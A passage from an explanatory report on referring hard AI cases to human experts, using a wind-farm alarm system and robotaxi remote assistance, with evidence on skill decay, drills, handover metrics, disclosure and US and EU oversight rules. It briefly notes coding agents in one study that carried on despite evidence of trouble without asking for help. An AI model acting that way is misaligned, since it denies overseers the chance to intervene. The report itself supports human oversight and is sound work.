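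The study does not establish that the doctors had come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it, though that is the obvious interpretation. It was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without AI, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been more rushed or the patients may have been different. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, still below the original 28.4%, which suggests that something besides lost skill lowered the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex, but could not rule out others.

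Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. A change of habit is more plausible and would be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors, rather than examinations, to a period with AI, then test all of them without it, immediately and again some weeks later.

To see which skills fade, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014, taking away the automation in stages. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

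Pilots' hand-flying skills can fade too. In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots on short-haul routes, who land much more often, flew more precisely than those on long-haul routes. The two groups also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much practice matters.

A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues also found that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by over one standard deviation, enough to move an average performer to around the bottom tenth of the original group. Most of the participants had learned the task for the study, so an expert with 20 years' experience would probably lose less. Still, the turbine AI takes over diagnosis, the kind of skill these studies suggest is most at risk.

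### Why people miss rare faults

Experts can miss a rare fault even when their skills are intact, because people search less thoroughly for things they seldom find. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

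When targets are rare, people seem to give up on each image sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a find. Some of the misses are hasty mistakes. In a 2007 experiment by Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, participants no longer missed rare targets more often when they could correct their last answer. Radiologists also miss more when targets are rare. In 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues reported on a set of mammograms that they had slipped into a clinic's normal work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the same mammograms in a session where half of the cases were cancers.

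This effect favours referral over continuous supervision. Only 2% of the wind farm's alarms are hard, so a specialist who watched every alarm would be searching for rare targets. Of the alarms that a fairly good detector refers, between a quarter and a half are hard.

It also means that false referrals do more harm than wasting specialists' time. If only one referral in 29 is a hard alarm, specialists will learn that referrals are usually nothing and may look at each one less carefully. Lowering the threshold for referral to be safe could therefore make them miss more of the hard alarms they see.

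### Practising on simulators and planted cases

Short, frequent practice keeps some emergency skills fresh. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Robert Anderson and colleagues had hospital staff practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation on a manikin at different intervals. A year later, 58% of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% every six months and 15% once a year. But only 26 people in the monthly group completed the trial, while 46 to 48 did in each of the other groups. Those who stayed in the monthly group may have been the most motivated, which would have raised that group's score, and monthly practice is evidently hard to keep up.

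Resuscitation follows a fixed routine, so it suits this kind of practice better than diagnosing an unfamiliar gearbox does. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Training can still give people experience of known but rare faults and practice in general problem-solving. The simulator can be simple unless the skill depends on fast, precise reactions. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) go further in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, counting training itself among the standard remedies that can make a problem worse.

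A sensible exercise for a wind farm specialist would be to work through an old alarm whose cause has been confirmed. The specialist would get the original recordings without the diagnosis, decide which further tests to request, and then find out what the fault was. Seeing the answer matters because practice without feedback can strengthen a mistaken habit.

Planted cases put the same exercise into the normal queue, where the specialist doesn't know which alarm is a test. Airport X-ray machines, for example, add images of weapons to scans of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. A 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues gives some support for this approach. People missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback. This was a laboratory task, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts in a job or whether it extends to faults that nobody has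 planted.

A few planted cases may be enough. If only one referral in 29 is hard, adding four old hard alarms a day would raise the share to about one in ten and take an hour of specialist time. The software must reveal that a case is a test before the specialist sends out a technician, and it should hold back planted cases whenever real alarms are waiting. Bainbridge warned against making the automation fail artificially to keep people attentive, because they would then stop trusting it. Replaying real old cases to staff who know that some of their referrals are tests avoids that problem.

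### Routine work as practice

The most natural way to stay skilled is to keep doing some of the ordinary work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. The Alibaba results point in a similar direction. Workers who supervised the AI did slightly better on the chats they handled from start to finish, but the experiment lasted only 17 days, which is too short to show much about whether ordinary work preserved their skills. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a company should have separate AI supervisors. Specialised supervisors might notice a frustrated customer sooner, but they would lose touch with normal cases and spend their days with unhappy people.

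Routine work takes up time that experts need for hard cases. Suppose the two turbine specialists handle one ordinary alarm an hour between them, in addition to their 4.7 referrals. If these alarms join the same queue as the referrals, the average wait rises from 8 minutes to about 15. If the specialists were already receiving 7.6 referrals an hour, adding one alarm an hour would exceed their capacity of eight cases, and the backlog would never clear.

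Much of this conflict disappears if the practice can be interrupted. At 4.7 referrals an hour, the specialists are idle for 41% of the time, or more than six and a half hours a day between them. They could spend some of that time on ordinary alarms and stop when a referral arrives. Hardly anyone would wait longer, though switching between cases risks errors. At 7.6 referrals an hour, the specialists have only 48 idle minutes a day between them. Managers who see idle specialists as waste may cut staff until no time remains for practice, and the damage to specialists' skills would not appear in that year's figures.

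Practice could also pay for itself. Suppose giving specialists eight ordinary alarms a day, at 60 each, stops their error rate rising from 5% to 8%. With 38 referrals a day and a wrong diagnosis costing 3,000, this would cost 480 a day and save 3,420. These error rates are invented, and the colonoscopy and pilot studies are too different from turbine work to provide real ones. The wind farm would have to test its own specialists on old cases with known answers, and repeat the test after a few months.

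If the software picks the ordinary alarms at random from those the AI has settled, and hides the AI's diagnosis, specialists get practice and the organisation can check cases that nobody would otherwise review. But about 98% of these alarms are easy, so a specialist who reviewed only these would again be searching for rare faults, and would get little practice with hard cases. A mixture of random alarms and old hard cases would provide both practice and checking better than either alone.

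Sharing work among more people also gives each of them less experience. If a fault occurs twice a year, each of two specialists sees it about once a year, while each of six sees it about once every three years. Larger teams have shorter queues, but they need to discuss unusual cases so that members learn from cases they didn't handle.

### Training successors

The specialists who now take over from AI systems learned their work before AI did most of it. Practice can help them keep their skills, but their successors will have to learn those skills first. Bainbridge reported the same concern in 1983, when former manual operators were running automated plants and later generations could not be expected to have their skills.

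Matt Beane observed a version of this problem in operating theatres. In traditional surgery, trainees had to help because the surgeon needed more hands. A surgical robot let one surgeon do nearly everything, so many trainees mostly watched. In his 2019 study, the few who became skilled often did so by bending the rules, for example by specialising early or operating with too little supervision.

AI assistance can also get in the way of learning when trainees do the work themselves. In a randomised experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in 2026, 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. The test came straight after a short task, so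 it doesn't show what happens over a career.

Organisations that use AI for the middle tiers of technical support should take particular care, because staff in those tiers, such as those in a maintenance control centre, learn skills they later need as specialists. If an AI takes over their work, the organisation saves their wages at first, but in ten years it may have nobody ready to replace its experts.

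One way to prevent this is to let trainees diagnose some alarms before they see the AI's answer, with a specialist reviewing the result. If each review takes five minutes, 12 cases a day take up an hour of a specialist's time. Trainees would need five years to see ten examples of a fault that occurs twice a year, but with an archive of recordings, tests and confirmed diagnoses they could work through all ten in a week. The organisation has to start keeping that archive while it still has specialists who can explain the cases.

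## Testing the whole chain and learning from each handover

A wind farm with a good detector, a short queue and skilled specialists can still mishandle a quarter of its hard alarms. Suppose the AI detects 90% of them, 90% of the detected alarms reach a specialist in time, and the specialist resolves 90% of those correctly. The share that ends well is

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 73%

Out of 20 hard alarms a day, five or six end badly, even though each step looks good on its own. The Waymo car in Austin stopped safely and asked for help, but one wrong answer made the handover fail.

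Multiplying the percentages gives an exact result if each one covers only the cases that got through the step before. In practice, different teams often test different steps on different cases, and multiplying their results assumes that the steps fail independently. A storm or a power cut can make them all fail together. Suppose each step works 95% of the time on nine days out of ten and 45% of the time on the tenth, which still averages 90%. Then 86% of hard cases end well on the nine ordinary days, but only 9% on the tenth. If the tenth day also brings ten times as many hard cases as an ordinary day, fewer than half of all hard cases end well.

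Improving one step can also make another worse. Referring 200 alarms a day instead of 60 would catch three more of the hard ones, but would far exceed the 64 cases the specialists have time for. An organisation therefore has to test each step and also follow hard cases from start to finish.

### What to measure

Five measures cover most of the chain:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Missed cases | Cases the AI settled alone and got wrong, as a share of all the cases it settled |
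| False referrals | Referrals in which the AI's own answer was right, as a share of all referrals |
| Time to first useful action | Time from the first evidence of trouble to the first step that makes harm less likely |
| Expert reversals | Referrals in which the expert rejects the AI's proposed answer, as a share of all referrals |
| Performance under surge | The other four measures, plus the longest wait, when referrals arrive at several times the usual rate |

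Missed cases are the hardest to count, because somebody has to look for them among the cases the AI kept. When the turbine AI refers 60 alarms a day, it keeps 940 and gets five of them wrong. A specialist who reviews the kept alarms at random finds, on average, one mistake per 188 alarms, or one per 47 hours of work.

Reviewing more of the borderline cases makes this quicker. In the earlier example, the 140 alarms that the AI came closest to referring contained three of the five mistakes, and the other 800 contained two. Suppose the specialists review one in 20 of the borderline alarms and one in 100 of the rest, where the AI was more confident. Over 20 days, that comes to 300 reviews, or just under four hours a day. Each borderline mistake they find then represents about 20, and each mistake among the rest about 100. They would expect to find three borderline mistakes and, more often than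 not, none among the rest. That gives an estimate of 60 missed cases when the true number is 100. If they found one among the rest, the estimate would jump to 160. Sampling the confident cases gives only a rough figure, but without it the specialists could not find any of the AI's confident mistakes.

Some faults, such as the cracked mounting that looks like a sensor fault, leave no trace in the data, so reviewing the same data can't reveal them, but later events can. If a turbine breaks down within a month of the AI closing an alarm on it, somebody should check whether the AI missed the cause. This check takes little of the specialists' time, but it finds only the mistakes that led to a visible failure.

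To count false referrals, where the AI's own answer was already right, the AI has to record that answer before the expert replies. The rate at which experts reverse the AI's proposals is available sooner, because nobody has to wait for the true diagnosis, but it can mislead. If it falls from 25% to 5%, the AI may be referring more easy cases, or the specialists may be approving its proposals without checking them. Including a few old cases with deliberately wrong proposals would show whether the specialists are checking. The organisation should also count expert answers that later evidence overturns, because the rule for when to refer depends on the expert's error rate.

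The time to the first useful action should be measured from when the evidence appears in the data. Starting at the referral would leave out any time the AI spent continuing despite the evidence, as some of the coding agents did in Chen and colleagues' study. For turbine 14, the first useful action was the reduction to half power, two minutes after the vibration began. The time until the specialist's instruction is also worth recording, because the turbine loses income until then.

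### Drills

Ordinary operation rarely tests the whole chain, so organisations have to create some failures themselves, as large software companies have done for years. In 2011, Netflix described a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A related program, Latency Monkey, slows down communication between services. Both test whether the rest of the system copes.

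Google runs a yearly exercise in which staff act out disasters, such as an earthquake that cuts off the company's headquarters. Kripa Krishnan, who managed the programme, wrote in 2012 about a test in which a data centre had to run on its generators. Staff needed more diesel but didn't know who could approve the expense, and one employee offered to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card. The weak point was the approval process, which a purely technical test would not have checked.

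A drill for unfamiliar cases should begin with the raw data. The wind farm could feed in an old recording of a rare fault that the AI has never trained on, and follow it through detection, routing, briefing and diagnosis. Putting the case straight into the specialists' queue would test only the last steps. The software has to stop the exercise before anyone shuts down a turbine or sends out a technician.

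It is best to test how a system handles many simultaneous requests in simulation first. A robotaxi company could replay 800 requests arriving within a minute and see how long the last car waits, whether the software groups related requests and whether stopped cars send new ones. It should then repeat part of the exercise with real assistants, because a simulation won't show whether they understand the grouped requests or know who is allowed to pause the fleet.

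An audit of procedures can't replace a test of the whole chain. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres, examined training and daily operations, and confirmed that the company followed the industry's recommended practice. Waymo's description of the audit doesn't include a test under heavy load. That December, the San Francisco blackout overloaded the assistants.

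To simulate a lost connection, the testers can cut the link before the request goes out, while the expert is reading, or just after the expert has replied. The last test is the most revealing, because the expert believes the case is closed while the system is still waiting. To simulate an absent expert, they can ask the specialist on duty to ignore a test referral, then check that the AI contacts the second specialist and, if nobody answers, shuts down a simulated turbine on time.

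Reliable experts can make such drills more necessary. *Site Reliability Engineering* describes Chubby, an internal Google service that failed so rarely that other teams built systems that could not work without it. Google's engineers began shutting it down on purpose in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised. If remote assistants have answered within seconds for a year, developers may have come to rely on those answers without realising it. Withholding them for a few minutes, first in simulation and then on a closed course, would show whether the cars stay safe without help.

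### Making one answer serve many cases

Suppose the specialist has an oil sample taken from turbine 14, finds metal in it and diagnoses a worn bearing. The simplest thing to keep is a labelled case, with the recordings and the confirmed diagnosis. A searchable record adds what the specialist noticed and which test confirmed the diagnosis, so a colleague can use it next time. A changed rule applies without anyone searching, for example by triggering a request for an oil sample whenever this gearbox produces this vibration. Retraining the model could let it recognise variations that no rule describes, but that requires far more than one case.

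Xerox built a searchable record of this kind, called Eureka, for its copier repair technicians. The anthropologist Julian Orr had watched the technicians at work and found that they learned to handle difficult machines largely by telling each other stories about them. Eureka began in France in the 1990s and let technicians write up problems that the manuals did not solve. An expert on the machine checked each tip before Xerox released it to everyone with the author's name attached. Daniel Bobrow and Jack Whalen described the system's history in 2002.

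In one often-told example, a technician in Brazil was about to replace a colour machine worth about $40,000 when a tip from a colleague in Montreal pointed to a faulty part that cost less than a dollar. The company's own commonly quoted estimate puts total savings at about $100 million, but repair costs can fall for other reasons, so the procedure is more instructive than the figure. Expert review kept bad tips out, and technicians could still judge whether a tip fitted their machine. An AI system can search such records for every alarm, but it may apply a tip to a machine its author never had in mind.

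In robotics, a person's answer to one robot can improve a whole fleet. A robot that learns only from an expert's demonstrations gets into trouble when a small error takes it into a situation the expert never demonstrated. In DAgger, a method Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011, the robot acts, the expert says what it should do in the situations it reaches, and the robot is trained again with those answers. A robot's requests for help come from situations of this kind.

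Ryan Hoque and colleagues extended this to fleets in 2022 with Fleet-DAgger, a method that assigns the few available people to robots and then trains a shared control program on everything those people did. In simulations with 100 robots, the robots achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as they did with alternative methods. Trained programs stood in for the humans, so this does not show how well the method copes with people who are tired or make mistakes. A smaller test used four real robot arms and two people.

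Motional reports something similar with its self-driving cars. It turns path plans that its staff have reviewed into training data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. If the number of other interactions had stayed the same, those about obstacles would have fallen by more than 99%. But Motional did not disclose the totals, and the share would also fall if more kinds of problem had begun to trigger remote interactions.

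An answer can also improve the experts' own work. When staff at May Mobility could have handled a session better, the company builds a simulation of the event and uses it for training. It could also test each new version of the driving software on the same recordings, so that an old problem doesn't return unnoticed.

### When to stop asking

The AI can stop referring a type of case when there is good evidence that its error rate is below the referral threshold, which is about 7% on the wind farm. If the AI's recorded answer matched the confirmed diagnosis in all of 42 cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 7%. KL-PBD, the cautious rule that Saketos and colleagues proposed, requires at least 193 cases because it must stay reliable over 100,000 decisions.

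For a fault that occurs twice a year, 42 cases would take 21 years to collect, so the AI should normally keep asking about rare faults. The cases also have to be similar enough to count as one type, and the AI must have recorded its answer without knowing the specialist's. Even after it stops asking routinely, the AI should still refer a few cases at random to reveal any decline that selective feedback would hide. It should resume regular referrals after a change of gearbox, sensor or model version.

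Learning from a single answer is risky even when the expert is right. Suppose the specialist decides that a vibration on turbine 14 is harmless because the turbine is running at half power. If the AI records only that the vibration is harmless, it will ignore the same signal at full power, when it may mean serious damage. The record should include the conditions the answer depended on, and an expert should confirm how widely the answer applies.

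Wrong answers are worse. If Waymo had used the assistant's "No" in Austin as a training label without checking it, its software would have learned that the signals were off in a picture of a stopped school bus, and the mistake would have spread from one car to the fleet. Before adopting a new rule, engineers can run it on the archive of confirmed cases and see which diagnoses change. A second expert should check any rule that would affect many cases or allow a dangerous action. Retraining requires a broader check, because it can change the model's answers and confidence on cases unrelated to the new example.

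### What the vehicle companies would not disclose

Outsiders can do little of this checking for driverless vehicles. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their staff help the vehicles. Their letters contain these answers and reasons:

| Company | Answer on frequency | Reason for not giving a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It "varies" | Operational details are proprietary |
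| May Mobility | It changes continually | Figures are confidential, not comparable and could mislead |
| Motional | None, apart from the falling share of obstacles | None |
| Nuro | None | Security, privacy and proprietary information |
| Tesla | None; the letter skips the question | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | Requests per mile have fallen | Trade secrets; the raw number is "not material" |
| Zoox | None | None |

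May Mobility is partly right about comparability. A raw count would make Waymo look worse than Motional, for example, because Waymo's cars request help earlier and often no longer need the answer by the time it arrives. Common definitions would largely solve this. Companies could report how many requests their vehicles send per thousand miles, how many a person answers, and how many answers change what the vehicle does. The senator had asked for the frequency of sessions and the share that altered the driving plan.

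Commercial secrecy is a better argument for reporting to a regulator in confidence than for not reporting at all. It is also unclear what Waymo considers secret. In its letter, the company lists the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but also gives the numbers of assistants and vehicles needed to calculate it. Two weeks later, Waymo declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio, according to SFCTA.

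In November 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later stopped funding, told CNBC that its cars received human help every four to five miles. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. If they asked for help as often as Cruise's did, each of Waymo's 70 assistants would get a request about every 48 seconds, which would leave almost no room for a surge. If they asked a tenth as often, each would get one about every eight minutes, which would leave plenty. Without Waymo's own rate, it is unclear how much room its assistants have.

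Even so, a low rate would not prove the vehicles are competent. A car that fails to recognise a closed lane may not ask for help, so the public would also need to know about cases the cars missed.

### Rules in the United States

No federal standards governed remote assistance when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its findings in spring 2026. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and individual permissions can add conditions. Zoox's NHTSA exemption, for example, expressly allows remote guidance and requires training and reporting.

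California goes further, with rules announced by its DMV on 28 April 2026 that set licence, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Companies must direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an official's message. The department, which could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, can now also limit a company's fleet size, speed, location or operation in bad weather. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

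The new reporting duties still do not show how often assistants help. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies no longer have to report disengagements, when a test vehicle's automated mode switched off. They must instead report immobilisations, in commercial services as well as tests. An immobilisation is a stop in an active traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The report must include how long the vehicle was stopped, what the company tried first, and whether the vehicle blocked emergency services, stood on rail tracks or was one of several that stopped at once.

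These details would have been useful after the San Francisco blackout, but the definition of an immobilisation excludes a car that moves off by itself once an assistant has answered. If the 63 known retrievals were the only ones, about 4% of that day's 1,593 stoppages would count as immobilisations. Cars waiting in a slow queue for advice could therefore block many streets, and few of them would appear in the figures.

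### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
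- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Oversight must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There may be exceptions for police, border control, migration and asylum.

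Article 14 concerns what people can do to the system. It doesn't explicitly require the system to notice a case beyond its competence or ask for help, and it sets no maximum wait for an expert. A provider could supply a stop button and clear instructions while the AI kept deciding hard cases by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a separate criticism, that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

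The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postponed it in July. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems was finished by then.

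Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers new units of an unchanged model. An older AI system could therefore remain in use for years without meeting Article 14.

Driverless cars come under vehicle-approval law, which is among the sector rules that take precedence, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Article 14 doesn't bind them directly, but vehicle law is due to incorporate corresponding requirements. The July amendment treats machinery the same way. If the wind farm's AI were a safety component of the turbines, its oversight duties would come from machinery law, for which the Commission must have new requirements in force by 2 August 2028. If it were a safety component in managing the electricity supply, Article 14 could apply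 directly from December 2027. An AI that only suggests diagnoses might fall under neither, even though a wrong diagnosis could still destroy a gearbox.
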